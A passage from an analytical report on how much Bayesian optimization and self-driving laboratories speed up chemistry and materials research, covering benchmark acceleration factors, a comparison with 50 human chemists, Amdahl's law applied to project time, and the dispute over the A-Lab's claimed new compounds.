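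The 56-fold reduction in tests may also reflect an oversized grid rather than clever searching. The algorithm spread those 32 tests across the space by choosing designs for which its model's predictions were most uncertain, rather than searching for tough designs. If 32 well-spread tests can match 1,800, the grid was probably much larger than it needed to be. Rohr and colleagues warn that guided search looks artificially good when the grid is finer than the scale on which results vary.

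The gains are smaller when measured against random search on the same structures. Adesiji and colleagues list a later study that replayed the toughness data with three statistical models and found factors of 2, 4 and 8. They put the enhancement factor in Gongora's own experiments at 1.2.

The largest factor in the review, 100, comes from MacLeod, Parlane and colleagues (2022), in *A self-driving laboratory advances the Pareto front for material properties*. They used an upgraded version of Ada, the thin-film laboratory, to make palladium films that conduct electricity well but need little heating. These aims conflict, so the algorithm looked for the Pareto front, the set of films for which any gain on one aim means a loss on the other. It varied the mixture of two fuels, the ratio of fuel to oxidizer, the concentration and the heating temperature.

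Over four campaigns and 253 experiments, Ada found recipes for conductive films at about 190 °C, which is low enough to coat some plastics. Earlier work with this technique had needed 250 °C. The team didn't run a physical campaign with random search for comparison, so the factor of 100 comes from a simulation. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of all four campaigns and ran 1,000 simulated searches on it. Without measurement noise, fewer than 100 guided experiments did better than 10,000 random ones. With noise, the guided search still did better, but by less.

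This test favours a large speedup partly because its target is very strict. For a single aim, 10,000 random experiments give an even chance of hitting the top 0.007% of settings, and few laboratories need a result that rare. The simulated surface also suits the algorithm, because the surface and the algorithm's model are both Gaussian processes and share assumptions about how smoothly results vary. *A self-driving laboratory for optimizing thin-film materials*, MacLeod's doctoral thesis on the same system, reports a speedup of 10 times for this task, also from simulation but relative to grid search.

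### Contrast, roughness and noise

Every study has its own search space, so it is hard to tell whether a large factor reflects a good algorithm or a favourable problem. Adesiji and colleagues investigated this by running the same algorithm on artificial problems with two settings and a single peak. They changed one property of the problem at a time and compared 100 guided campaigns with random search on each version.

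They first varied the contrast, which is the best possible result divided by the median result:

$$C = \frac{y^*}{\text{median}(y)}$$

A single random experiment typically gives the median result, so the enhancement factor over random search can't exceed the contrast, $C$. If the best possible alloy is only 1.3 times as strong as the median one, even a perfect algorithm has an enhancement factor of at most 1.3. In the simulations, the peak enhancement factor rose with contrast, while the acceleration factor barely changed. This is a good reason not to compare enhancement factors between materials.

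Roughness had a different effect. Adesiji and colleagues measured it by the steepest slope anywhere in the space, after scaling each setting to run from 0 to 1. The number of guided experiments needed rose in proportion to this slope. The advantage over random search also rose, though not necessarily in proportion. Geometry helps explain the larger advantage. A peak half as wide in two dimensions covers a quarter of the area, so random search needs four times as many experiments to hit it. If the guided search needs only twice as many, its acceleration factor doubles. With six settings, halving the width cuts the peak's volume by a factor of 64, so random search needs 64 times as many experiments.

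Guided search's advantage over random search can't keep growing indefinitely as the peak narrows, because nearby experiments give no sign of a very narrow peak, and the algorithm then does no better than random search. The advantage is therefore largest on problems that are hard for random search but still smooth enough for a model to learn.

Noise slowed the guided campaigns, especially on the roughest problems, where the number of experiments needed rose steeply. Adesiji and colleagues conclude that noise affects the acceleration factor more than the enhancement factor. A speedup measured in a noise-free simulation is therefore likely to be smaller in a real laboratory.

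In the simulations, the peak came later for rougher problems. The rule of 10 to 20 experiments per dimension therefore describes the kinds of materials that researchers have studied so far, and a harder problem could need many more.

### Benchmarks since the review

Newer work has improved the benchmarks more than it has changed the measured speedups. *RECOB* (Xie, Wan and Chen, 2026) compared ten ways of choosing experiments, including random search, on 14 single-goal tasks drawn from physical experiments in chemistry and materials science. On each task, every method received the same ten starting results and then chose 100 experiments, and the team repeated this 20 times. Methods that built a model of the results generally beat those that ignored them. HEBO, a Bayesian optimization package, had the best overall rank.

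Most of these tests replaced the laboratory with a statistical model that can predict results for untried settings. On data held back from training, the models explained between 26% and 94% of the variation in results on average, depending on the task. To check whether model quality affected their conclusions, Xie and colleagues retrained the models and also replayed the original measurements. The broad order of the methods stayed the same, but the exact ranking changed on some tasks. The simulated tests also left out measurement noise, so the gaps between methods could be smaller in practice.

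Other recent tests compare new systems with stronger methods than random search. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026) tests a system in which a language model plans experiments in a closed loop. On NewtonBench, a test of recovering physical laws from simulated experiments, rival methods needed 2.2 to 2.9 times as many experiments to match the system's score. On a chemistry benchmark, the strongest methods without a language model needed more than 2.3 times as many, and a language model working alone needed about six times as many. The target was the score the new system had reached when its budget ran out. This tends to favour the new system, because a rival that levels off just below that score may need many more experiments to close a small gap.

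A method that is twice as fast as good Bayesian optimization could be ten times as fast as random search, so factors of 2 or 3 are not necessarily worse than the larger, older figures. The same applies to the colour-matching tests by Qin and colleagues, which used Bayesian optimization as the baseline.

*Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026) recommends that laboratories report both the cost or time to reach a target and the best result within a fixed budget, and compare them with random search, evenly spread designs and standard Bayesian optimization. *Return on Experiment* (2026) criticizes counting only the experiments needed to reach a target, since a failed experiment can still rule out part of the search space. It proposes dividing the information gained by the total resources used, including reagents, time and computing. This measure would credit the kind of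 learning that Rohr's third goal required, but it depends on the model estimating its own uncertainty accurately.

### A checklist for reading a claimed speedup

- What was the reference strategy? Against random search, a factor between 4 and 10 is ordinary. Against a grid, check how fine the grid was and whether the factor counts all of it. A factor over random search says little about the gain over skilled people.
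- What was the target, and when did the team choose it? A target set before the campaign is more convincing than one taken from the results. It also helps to ask whether anyone needs a result that good, because very strict targets produce very large factors.
- Where did the results come from? Physical campaigns include noise and equipment faults. Replaying old measurements keeps some of the noise but limits the search to settings that someone has already tried. A fitted surface may be smoother than the real problem, especially where the original data were thin.
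- How many times did the team repeat each campaign? Both guided and random searches depend on luck, particularly early on. A ratio of two single runs could easily be off by a factor of two.
- Which experiments did the team leave out? Adesiji and colleagues note that benchmarks often omit the work of setting the limits of the search space and developing the laboratory. Starting data and final checks can also go uncounted.

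Counting set-up experiments can turn a measured speedup into a slowdown. Suppose a guided campaign takes 20 experiments and random search takes 100, but tuning the guided algorithm took another 100. The acceleration factor is 5 without the tuning and 100/120, or 0.83, with it. If the laboratory uses the same tuned algorithm for ten such campaigns, the totals are 300 experiments for guided search and 1,000 for random search, and the factor is 3.3. Set-up experiments that random search would also need belong in both totals.

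The second-largest factor in the review, 61, comes from a laboratory that makes perovskite solar cells. That comparison used a Latin hypercube as the reference and took its results from a statistical model trained on earlier experiments. The same team also ran a physical comparison with a budget of fewer than 100 conditions. Within 85 conditions, the algorithm found four times as many high-performing films as the Latin hypercube.

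## Measured speedups over human experts

In a good laboratory, a chemist or engineer with years of experience already chooses the experiments. An algorithm would replace those choices, not the Latin hypercubes or random search that serve as convenient references. Adesiji and colleagues call human choice the state of the art outside autonomous laboratories. An algorithm six times as fast as random search might be six times as fast as a poor experimenter but no faster than an excellent one.

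Few of the benchmarks measure the gain over skilled people, which an estimate for AI research needs. In their review of 42 studies, Adesiji and colleagues describe two comparisons with people and list a third in a table. One obstacle is that a person who has optimized a reaction once knows the answer, so each repeat needs a new person, while an algorithm can start again from nothing any number of times. People also differ a lot, so a fair average takes dozens of them. Testing 50 chemists on 100 real experiments each would require 5,000 experiments.

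### Fifty chemists and one reaction

In *Bayesian reaction optimization as a tool for chemical synthesis* (2021), Shields, Stevens and colleagues at Princeton University and the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb ran every possible experiment in advance for a palladium-catalysed reaction from the synthesis of a compound of medical interest. They allowed 12 ligands (molecules that attach to the palladium and change how it behaves), four bases, four solvents, three temperatures and three concentrations, which gave 1,728 combinations. Most produced little or no product, while the best three gave a yield of essentially 100%, all with the same unconventional ligand.

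The team then turned the table of results into an online game. The 50 players included engineers, process chemists and medicinal chemists from the company, along with graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and faculty from four universities. In each round, a player picked five recipes and saw the real yield of each. Players had up to 20 rounds, or 100 experiments, and could stop early if they thought they had found the best recipe.

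The human experts were compared with Bayesian optimization using expected improvement, which also chose five recipes per round, with the first five picked at random. The team ran the algorithm 50 times from different starting points.

The people started better, with a best first-round yield that was on average 15 percentage points higher than the best of five random recipes. By the end of the third round, or 15 experiments, the optimizer's average had overtaken theirs, and after the fifth round its lead was statistically significant. All 50 of its runs passed 99% yield within the budget, typically within 50 experiments. Of the 50 people, 28 came within 1% of the best yield and 32 within 5%.

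Adesiji and colleagues write that the optimizer found a global optimum that none of the experts found. This may be true of the very best recipes, but it understates how well the experts did. More than half of them came within 1% of the same yield, which for most purposes solved the problem. A referee pointed out in Nature's *Peer Review File* (2021) that the team had no repeat measurements to show that yields of 99% and 100% really differ.

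The later rounds are harder to interpret because most players quit before round 20. Shields and colleagues therefore calculated lower and upper bounds on the human average. The lower bound assumes that players who stopped would not have improved any further, and the upper bound assumes that they would all have reached 100% in the next round. The optimizer's average was clearly above the lower bound but statistically indistinguishable from the upper bound. In the first ten rounds, the average of the players still in the game stayed close to the lower bound.

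The published results don't include an acceleration factor, but they limit its possible values. At the yield where the two averages cross, the factor is 1. Of the 50 players, 28 came within 1% of the best yield, so the median player did so in at most 100 experiments. If a typical optimizer run took 50 experiments to get that close, it was at most twice as fast as the median player, or at most four times as fast if it took 25.

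The gain is larger for a laboratory that needs to be sure of success. One player had a 56% chance of coming within 1%. With three players working separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.44^3$, or about 91%. So a laboratory would need three chemists, each running a full campaign, to approach the reliability of one optimizer run.

The reaction doesn't seem unusually favourable to the algorithm. A random search through 1,728 recipes needs about 356 tests for an even chance of finding one of the best three. If the optimizer needs 50 tests, its acceleration factor over random search is about 7, well within the ordinary range. On the same reaction, the optimizer is perhaps twice as fast as a typical chemist, although the two comparisons use slightly different targets.

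### How fair the game was

The players were skilled to different degrees and in different ways. Process chemists optimize reactions for a living, whereas a professor may not have done it for years. The headline results pool all the players, so they measure the optimizer's gain over the average participant. Its gain over the best process chemist in the group was presumably smaller.

Motivation is harder to judge. A leader board gave players some reason to try, but they had to finish in one sitting, and the only penalty for a bad choice was a lower rank. In the game's story, the boss allowed a month for the work, with one batch per weekday. A chemist with a real month would spend some of each day thinking about the previous day's results, while a player could submit all 20 rounds as fast as the web page accepted them. Many players stopped early while still well short of the best yield, which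 suggests that many were satisfied too soon. In a real project, a manager asking for a better yield might have kept them going.

The rules also took away the players' usual tools. They could not consult books, websites or colleagues, and had to rely on what they knew and on a sortable table of their own results. In practice, a chemist facing an unfamiliar reaction would look up similar ones first. (The team made no attempt to check whether players shared results, which could have helped some of them.)

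The optimizer, however, had advantages that the number of experiments it ran doesn't reflect. Shields and colleagues describe it as starting the game with no knowledge. It had no results from this reaction, but they had tuned its settings on six earlier datasets, all from palladium-catalysed reactions. It also used quantum-chemical calculations of each ingredient's properties to compare ligands, while players had to judge their similarity from memory.

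Both sides benefited from choices chemists had made beforehand. The team used clustering software to group the available ligands by similarity, then used their own knowledge to pick 12. They left out one whole class based on their understanding of how the reaction works. The referee saw this as a serious flaw because nobody had tested the optimizer on a problem that experts hadn't already narrowed down. The team replied that they had designed the optimizer to work with an expert. Princeton University's *Doyle Lab creates open-source software to optimize reactions* makes the same point about machine learning generally: "there's always going to be a case where human expertise is valuable."

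The optimizer beat people at searching a list that people had written. Choosing which 12 ligands to consider is a large part of a chemist's skill, and the game did not measure it.

The same referee objected that the two sides started from different experiments, and proposed giving every player and the optimizer the same first results. The team had partly done this by rerunning the optimizer from the players' first-round choices instead of random ones. The rerun was ahead in the first round, as expected, but after that the two versions differed significantly only in rounds eight and nine. Nobody tested players from a random start, which would have separated the quality of their later choices from the benefit of a good opening.

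The referee also complained that comparisons with people were nothing new, and cited two earlier ones in chemistry with "identical outcomes". The reported agreement is mildly reassuring about the paper's result.

### One temperature, and a doubtful figure for electrolytes

The second comparison is much simpler because only one setting varies, so the task is to find the highest point on a curve. In *Tuning of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2022) simulated a search for the best temperature at which to make a material. Adesiji and colleagues report that human experts needed 13 to 14 trials and Bayesian optimization needed ten, a speedup of 1.3 to 1.4 times.

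The ten-trial result depended on a suitable acquisition function and settings, which the study aimed to find. *Search for the hyperparameters of Bayesian optimization for materials synthesis*, an earlier conference abstract by Nakayama, Shimizu and colleagues (2021), describes tuning the algorithm on a one-dimensional function that imitates materials synthesis. The experts had no comparable chance to practise. With settings chosen for a different problem, the optimizer might have lost some or all of its lead of three or four trials.

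Adesiji and colleagues expect the advantage to grow with the number of settings, because people find it hard to picture a space with many dimensions. This is plausible, since a person can sketch a curve on paper and see where the peak must be, but can't do the same for five settings at once. Comparing the two studies can't confirm it, because they also differ in almost everything else, including whether the experts knew anything useful about the problem.

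The third comparison probably doesn't compare choices of experiments. *Autonomous optimization of non-aqueous Li-ion battery electrolytes* (Dave, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) describes Clio, a robot the team built to mix battery electrolytes and measure how well they conduct. Clio varied the proportions of three solvents and the amount of a lithium salt, which gave more than 1,000 possible mixtures. Guided by Bayesian optimization, it ran 42 experiments in two working days and settled on the best region within about 15 experiments.

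The table compiled by Adesiji and colleagues lists two factors for this study, 6 for Bayesian optimization over random search and 1.3 for a comparison labeled "Random search vs. human". Elsewhere in the table, the tested method comes first and the reference second, so the label implies that random search was 1.3 times as fast as a person. Multiplying the two factors would then make Bayesian optimization 7.8 times as fast as a human expert.

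That multiplication isn't sound. The 6 comes from simulated campaigns that aimed for 98.5% of the highest possible conductivity. The 1.3 would share that target only if people had chosen mixtures until they reached the same conductivity, and the article by Dave and colleagues describes no such trial. It compares Clio with human work only on measurements per day, where Clio is probably ahead of an average operator, and on the volume of liquid per sample. The 1.3 therefore looks like a ratio of throughput. If so, 7.8 is the speedup of a robot that chooses well over a person who works by hand and picks mixtures at random.

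If the label were reversed, and people were 1.3 times as fast as random search, the algorithm's gain over them would be 6 divided by 1.3, or 4.6, but the article doesn't support that version either. Neither figure belongs in an estimate, so Nakayama's result is the only usable acceleration factor over people in the table.

Dave's simulations still help show how much an optimizer could improve on an expert. Below 95% of the maximum conductivity, Bayesian optimization had almost no advantage even over random search, because so many mixtures were nearly as good as the best. A battery engineer satisfied with 95% therefore had little to gain from a better way of choosing mixtures. The speedup over random search reached 6-fold at 98.5% of the maximum and 10-fold at the maximum.

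### Beating the standard recipe

Some of the more striking claims compare an algorithm's result with experts' usual recipe. After the referee objected that the game's list of recipes was too small, Shields and colleagues tried two other kinds of reaction, with 180,000 and 312,500 possible recipes. For the first, the company's usual conditions gave a yield of 60%, and the optimizer found conditions that gave 99%. For the second, the university laboratory's own published conditions gave 36%, and the optimizer reached 69%. According to the team's reply to the referee, the optimizer needed only a few dozen experiments for each reaction, about 0.02% of the possible recipes. The best temperatures and concentrations for the first reaction went against conventional wisdom.

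Dave's team similarly tested six of the mixtures Clio had found against one common mixture picked beforehand, using small battery cells. After fast charging, the best cell with a Clio mixture delivered 13% more charge than the best cell with the common one. The difference between the worst cells was 5%.

These results are useful to a chemist or a battery maker, but they are weak evidence about experiment selection because the humans ran no new experiments. A standard recipe is a first guess that has worked on other problems. A chemist who could run a few dozen experiments on the same reaction would surely have improved on 60%, perhaps to 80% or 99%. The speedup can't be calculated without knowing how many experiments that would have taken.

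### A head start against a faster rate of learning

The chemistry game suggests that people lead early because their knowledge helps most when there are no results yet. Algorithms may lead late because they keep exact track of dozens of results across several settings, which helps only once those results exist. If so, the speedup should depend heavily on how good a result the laboratory needs.

A small calculation shows how much. Let $g$ be the gap between the best yield so far and 100%, in percentage points, and suppose that each searcher halves it at a steady rate:

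$$g(n) = g_5 \times 2^{-(n-5)/h}$$

Here $n$ is the number of experiments, $g_5$ is the gap after the first five, and $h$ is the number of further experiments needed to halve the gap. Suppose people have a gap of 36 points after five experiments and halve it every 20 experiments, while the optimizer has a gap of 51 points and halves it every ten. These numbers are hypothetical, but as in the game, people lead by 15 points after five experiments and the optimizer catches up at about 15 experiments.

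The last column adds a mixed campaign, in which a person chooses the first five experiments and the optimizer chooses the rest. The factors are based on unrounded experiment counts.

| Target yield | People | Optimizer | Factor, optimizer over people | Person first, then optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 13 | 0.8 | 8 |
| 75% | 16 | 15 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 90% | 42 | 29 | 1.5 | 23 |
| 99% | 108 | 62 | 1.8 | 57 |

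With the same two searchers, the speedup factor ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 depending on the target, and approaches 2 for very strict targets. The person's knowledge saves the optimizer five experiments in every row, which is 40% of the work for a target of 70% but only 8% for a target of 99%. A good start saves a fixed number of experiments, so it matters less in longer campaigns, whereas faster learning saves more experiments the longer the campaign runs.

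The evidence fits this reasonably well. When Shields and colleagues gave their optimizer the players' first choices, most of the benefit was gone after one round. Similarly, Akke and colleagues estimated, with some uncertainty, that chemical knowledge is worth about one batch to language models. But both tests used a fixed list of options, and knowledge that shortens the list could be worth far more than one batch.

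Algorithms probably finish ahead partly because they try options that experts avoid, and not only because they keep better track of results. In the game, the three best recipes all used the unconventional ligand. Nature's second referee noted that the experts tended to avoid unfamiliar ligands, even when the results gave some reason to try them. The optimizer did not have this bias. Prior knowledge helped these players in round one but was holding them back by round ten.

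If people fall behind the optimizer because they lose track of results, a simple plot or a statistics package would close much of the gap. But if they have already ruled out the right answer, better tools for reading the results won't help until somebody tests the option they dismissed. The averages from the game can't separate these two explanations. A rerun in which players could see the optimizer's predictions but still made their own choices would help to do so.

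### A range for the speedup over experts

The evidence for a general figure is thin, since it comes mainly from one reaction and one simulated curve. An estimate still has to use some number, and these seem defensible for searches of the kind that autonomous laboratories carry out:

| Estimate | Acceleration factor over experts | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Short campaigns, easy targets, or experts with good tools and time to think |
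| Middle | 1.5 | A few settings, a demanding target and a competent specialist |
| High | 4 | Many settings, a very strict target, and a best answer that experts would tend to dismiss |

The low figure is plausible because, in the game, the optimizer did no better than the optimistic version of the human average and was slower than people on easy targets. The range goes no lower than 1 because a laboratory that owns the software can still use the expert's choices where they are better.

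The middle figure of 1.5 is a judgment based on two results. Nakayama's result gives 1.3 to 1.4, and the game gives at most about 2 for a typical player, if the optimizer typically took 50 experiments. Both probably overstate the algorithm's advantage somewhat, because its settings suited the test problem in Nakayama's study and the game's players could not consult books or colleagues. The players were also a mixed group, and researchers at an AI company or a leading laboratory may be better than average. But both problems were small, and the algorithm's advantage may be greater on larger ones. The figure of 1.5 assumes that these effects roughly cancel out.

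The high figure matches the game's upper limit if the optimizer typically finished in 25 experiments. It also agrees with a rough check against the wider literature, where speedups of 4 to 10 times over random search are common. If experts are about twice as fast as random search, which is a guess, the speedup over experts is 2 to 5 times. A tenfold speedup over experts would require either an unusually large gain over random search or experts who were barely better than chance. The players' first round shows that they were better than chance, at least at the start.

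Newer planners could raise the figure. A language model that combines knowledge of the chemistry with curve fitting might start as well as an expert and improve as quickly as an optimizer. If such a planner were reliably twice as fast as an optimizer that is itself 1.5 times as fast as experts at reaching the same target, it would be three times as fast as experts. The colour-matching tests by Qin and colleagues hint at a gain of that size, but Akke's larger comparison doesn't support it. For now, language models are a reason to take the high figure seriously, but they don't justify raising the middle one.

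All three figures describe particular algorithms, and the best possible selection could do much better. In the chemistry game, someone who already knew the answer would have needed one experiment, while the median player needed up to 100. A superhuman chemist would fall between the optimizer and that one-experiment limit. How close it could get to the limit depends on how much of the answer can be worked out from existing knowledge before running any experiments.

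## From fewer experiments to less calendar time

A chemist who could pick the best recipe on the first try would still have to order the ingredients, calibrate the instruments and check the result. These tasks limit the speedup of the whole project less when experiments take up a larger share of its time.

### Amdahl's law

A program doesn't run a hundred times as fast on a hundred processors, because some of its steps have to run one after another. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall speedup, and it applies equally well to research projects.

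Suppose a project takes a time $T$, and a share $p$ of that time goes to experiments that better selection could save. The experiments take $pT$ and everything else takes $(1-p)T$. If selection makes the experimental part $A$ times as fast, the project takes $(1-p)T + pT/A$. Dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/A}$$

With $A = 6$, the median in the benchmarks that Adesiji and colleagues collected, a project becomes 1.7 times as fast if it spends half its time on experiments and 4 times as fast if it spends 90% of its time on them.

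| Gain in the experimental part ($A$) | $p = 0.25$ | $p = 0.5$ | $p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 9.2 |
| Unlimited | 1.3 | 2.0 | 10 |

The first two rows use the middle and high estimates for the gain over human experts, and 100 is the largest factor in the published benchmarks. The speedup can't exceed $1/(1-p)$, however large $A$ becomes. With $p$ at 0.5, increasing $A$ from 6 to 100 raises the speedup only from 1.7 to 2. Keeping $A$ at 6 and halving the time for everything else raises it to 3.

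In the formula, $p$ is the share of time that experiments took before the improvement, which is easy to confuse with their share afterwards. A team that already uses an algorithm might find that experiments take one week in every two and set $p = 0.5$. But with $A = 6$, that one week of experiments would have taken six weeks without the algorithm, so the two weeks of work would have taken seven. The speedup is therefore 3.5, about twice what the formula gives for $p = 0.5$.

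Speeding up experiments in other ways also reduces their share of project time, so better selection then shortens the project by less. In the 30-week project described earlier, experiments took 18 weeks, and a selection gain of 3 made the project 1.7 times as fast. If the team first buys a robot that doubles throughput, experiments take nine weeks out of 21. The same selection gain then cuts the project from 21 weeks to 15, a speedup of 1.4.

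### Choosing in sequence

The $A$ in Amdahl's law is a ratio of times, but an acceleration factor is a ratio of experiment counts. The two are equal if the laboratory runs one experiment after another at a steady rate. They can differ greatly if it can run many at once, because random search can use all of that capacity, while an algorithm that learns from each result has to wait for it before choosing the next experiment.

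If random search needs 60 experiments to reach a target and an algorithm that chooses them one at a time needs 10, the acceleration factor is 6. The number of rounds depends on how many experiments the laboratory can run in parallel.

| Experiments at once | Rounds, random search | Rounds, one at a time | Speedup in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 10 | 6 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |

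The first row describes a laboratory that is short of capacity. If it has one reactor and each reaction takes a day, the algorithm cuts the work from 60 days to 10, so calendar time falls by the same factor of 6 as the number of experiments.

In the last row, the bottleneck is instead the wait for results. Suppose each experiment is a two-week weathering test of a coating and the laboratory has 60 test chambers. Random search fills all the chambers and finishes in two weeks. The algorithm runs 10 tests one after another, which takes 20 weeks. It uses 50 fewer samples, which could matter if each sample is expensive, but a team in a hurry would choose random search.

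Choosing experiments one at a time saves no time once the laboratory can run as many in parallel as the acceleration factor, which is six here.

Choosing in batches recovers part of the gain. Suppose the coating laboratory has six chambers, and the algorithm needs 18 tests instead of ten when it has to pick six at a time. That takes three rounds, or six weeks, compared with 20 weeks for random search, so the experimental part is 3.3 times as fast. If the project also needs eight weeks of preparation and 12 weeks of confirmation and production trials, it shrinks from 40 weeks to 26, a speedup of 1.5. If skilled people would have needed 30 tests rather than the 60 for random search, their project would have taken 30 weeks, and the algorithm's speedup over them is 30/26, or about 1.15. These numbers are hypothetical but not extreme, and with them an acceleration factor of 6 over random search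 becomes a 15% gain in project speed over skilled people.

Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that some measurements take seconds, such as recording a spectrum, while others take years, such as checking that a material stays stable in air. Software that waits for slow results makes little progress, so it may have to propose several rounds of experiments before any feedback arrives. One workaround is a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory that supplies provisional results until the real ones are ready. Another is a quick substitute measurement, such as hardness in place of tensile strength. Canty and colleagues warn that the simulation becomes less accurate over time, and that quick substitutes do badly in searches for new materials because their link to the slow measurement was worked out on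 known materials.

At the other extreme, some laboratories are so fast that saving experiments hardly matters. A review, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, describes a production line called LineOne that makes and tests an estimated 216 thin-film devices per workday. At that rate, 60 random experiments take a little over two hours, and a sixfold acceleration factor would save just under two hours. Selection matters for LineOne only when the target is so rare, or the number of settings so large, that random search would need many thousands of devices.

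### Building, repairing and checking

The robots take time to set up. A mobile robotic chemist at the University of Liverpool searched for better catalysts and improved their performance sixfold. ChemistryViews reports that the team needed about two years to set up the workflow, and that a person working by hand might have needed months for a similarly detailed study. Including set-up, the robot therefore took longer than a person might have for that one study. The team expects other laboratories to adopt its protocols much faster, and each further study spreads the set-up time more thinly. If a study takes six months by hand and one month by robot, a laboratory that spends two years on set-up saves time overall by the end of its fifth study. If the work takes only three months by hand, the laboratory breaks even after its twelfth.

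Much of the set-up work is software. Instruments from different makers often can't exchange data, and Canty and colleagues describe researchers spending a lot of time on "glue" programs to connect them. Research funders mostly pay for scientific results rather than this kind of engineering, which slows the work further.

Equipment breakdowns also add calendar time. Canty and colleagues point out that when researchers call a system closed-loop, they often don't count restocking and maintenance as human intervention. Reporting from 2026 suggests that people still step in regularly. At the A-Lab, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container stops the work, and Sisson writes that the robots can't always reset themselves. The usual reason, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), is that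 the robot arms in most of these laboratories don't check whether each movement worked. The LIRA module adds cameras and a model that interprets what they record, so the robot can detect and correct a misplaced vial.

These descriptions don't give the rate that an estimate needs. Suppose a laboratory runs 24 hours a day, 16 of them unattended, and on half of all nights something jams at a random moment and stays jammed until morning. The laboratory then loses an average of four hours a day, a sixth of its running time. Such losses reduce throughput but don't change the acceleration factor, which is one reason published acceleration factors look better than what people experience in the laboratory.

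Defining the search space also takes time. According to Canty and colleagues, expert users still enter scientific knowledge by hand, such as which combinations are impossible. Hur and Lee write that a person usually decides whether a proposed set of experiments is feasible and worth running. They want a language-model agent to make that judgment instead, and plan to compare it with human-guided design on the number of trials and how often each proposes experiments the laboratory can't run.

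Finally, somebody has to confirm the result. Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University, described one team's search for new compounds in a class of metal oxides. The researchers started from an AI model's predictions, removed compounds with rare or toxic elements and chose six to make. They confirmed one new crystal, a compound of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. Ben Savitzky, a physicist who worked on the measurements, expects the next attempt to go faster. Some autonomous laboratories save time by doing less to confirm their results. Canty and colleagues write that these laboratories often have to justify leaving out standard checks on a product's identity, because the checks are slower than the robots.

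### The A-Lab and its critics

The A-Lab is the best-known case of a laboratory that ran experiments faster than it could check the results. It tried to make inorganic compounds that calculations predicted to be stable. For each target, a model trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways of making it, and a second model proposed a temperature. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product by X-ray diffraction, which gives a pattern of peaks characteristic of each crystal. Software fitted the pattern to estimate how much of the product was the target. If it was more than half, the laboratory counted a success and moved on to the next target. Otherwise, an algorithm used the failed reactions to choose new ingredients.

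In November 2023, the team reported in Nature that the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. With some human help, the number of compounds rose to 43. Chemistry World (2024) puts the laboratory's pace at 21 experiments a day.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, pointed out serious problems on social media soon after publication. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others to go through all 43 products. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that none was new. It judged that most had been misidentified and the rest were already known. Of the 36 products that the laboratory's team had classed as full successes, 35 had at least one of four problems.

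| Problem | Products affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted arrangement of atoms, while a known compound with a more random arrangement exists | 24 |
| A fit to the X-ray pattern too poor to rely on | 18 |
| A fit that used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A correctly identified compound that others had already reported | 3 |

The most common problem came from the computer predictions, which gave every metal atom its own fixed place in the crystal. In real crystals, two metals often share the same places at random, as tin and antimony do in some compounds with lead. The predicted, ordered version of such a compound counts as new only if somebody shows that its atoms are ordered. X-rays may not show this, because tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost identically. Leeman and colleagues think that five of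 the laboratory's products were disordered compounds that chemists had already described in the 1980s.

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he argued confirmed the products. He accepted part of the criticism, writing, "We have no doubt that a human can perform a higher-quality refinement" (the fitting of the X-ray patterns). But he argued that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, not what the best human could do afterwards.

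Nature eventually published a correction. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because the training data had included it by mistake. They also reanalysed the remaining 40 reported successes by hand, and outside reviewers checked the work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. (This 36 is not the same set as the 36 in the table above.)

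The two sides are partly answering different questions. The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) counts a product as a success even if its atoms are partly disordered, so the problem critics raise most often doesn't count as a failure. By that rule, the laboratory made 36 of 57 targets, or 2.1 a day, compared with 2.4 a day in the original claim. Leeman counts zero materials new to science, and the correction doesn't give a different number. Any estimate of how much faster the A-Lab discovers materials depends on whether the numerator is targets made or new materials found.

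According to the corrected paper, the laboratory tried 353 recipes, 30% of which produced their target. It made 36 targets, 30 of them with recipes based on published literature. The algorithm that learned from failures improved the yield for nine targets, including six that earlier recipes had failed to produce at all. This closed loop therefore raised the number of targets made from 30 to 36, a gain of 20%. Most of the successful selection relied on chemists' published knowledge. The laboratory was fast mainly because its robots ran for 17 days without a break.

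Some failures had causes that no selection rule could fix. Eleven of the 17 targets that the laboratory failed to make involved slow reactions. The normal remedy is to regrind the powder and heat it again for longer or at a higher temperature, but regrinding wasn't among the options the algorithm could choose. When people did the regrinding by hand, two more targets formed.

### Fast selection and a faulty measurement

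An algorithm learns from whatever the instrument and its software report. The A-Lab stopped working on a target once it had passed, so a false pass both recorded a wrong result and ended work on that target. A random error does limited damage because the next result may correct it, but the error that Leeman and colleagues describe was systematic, and more experiments of the same kind would have repeated it.

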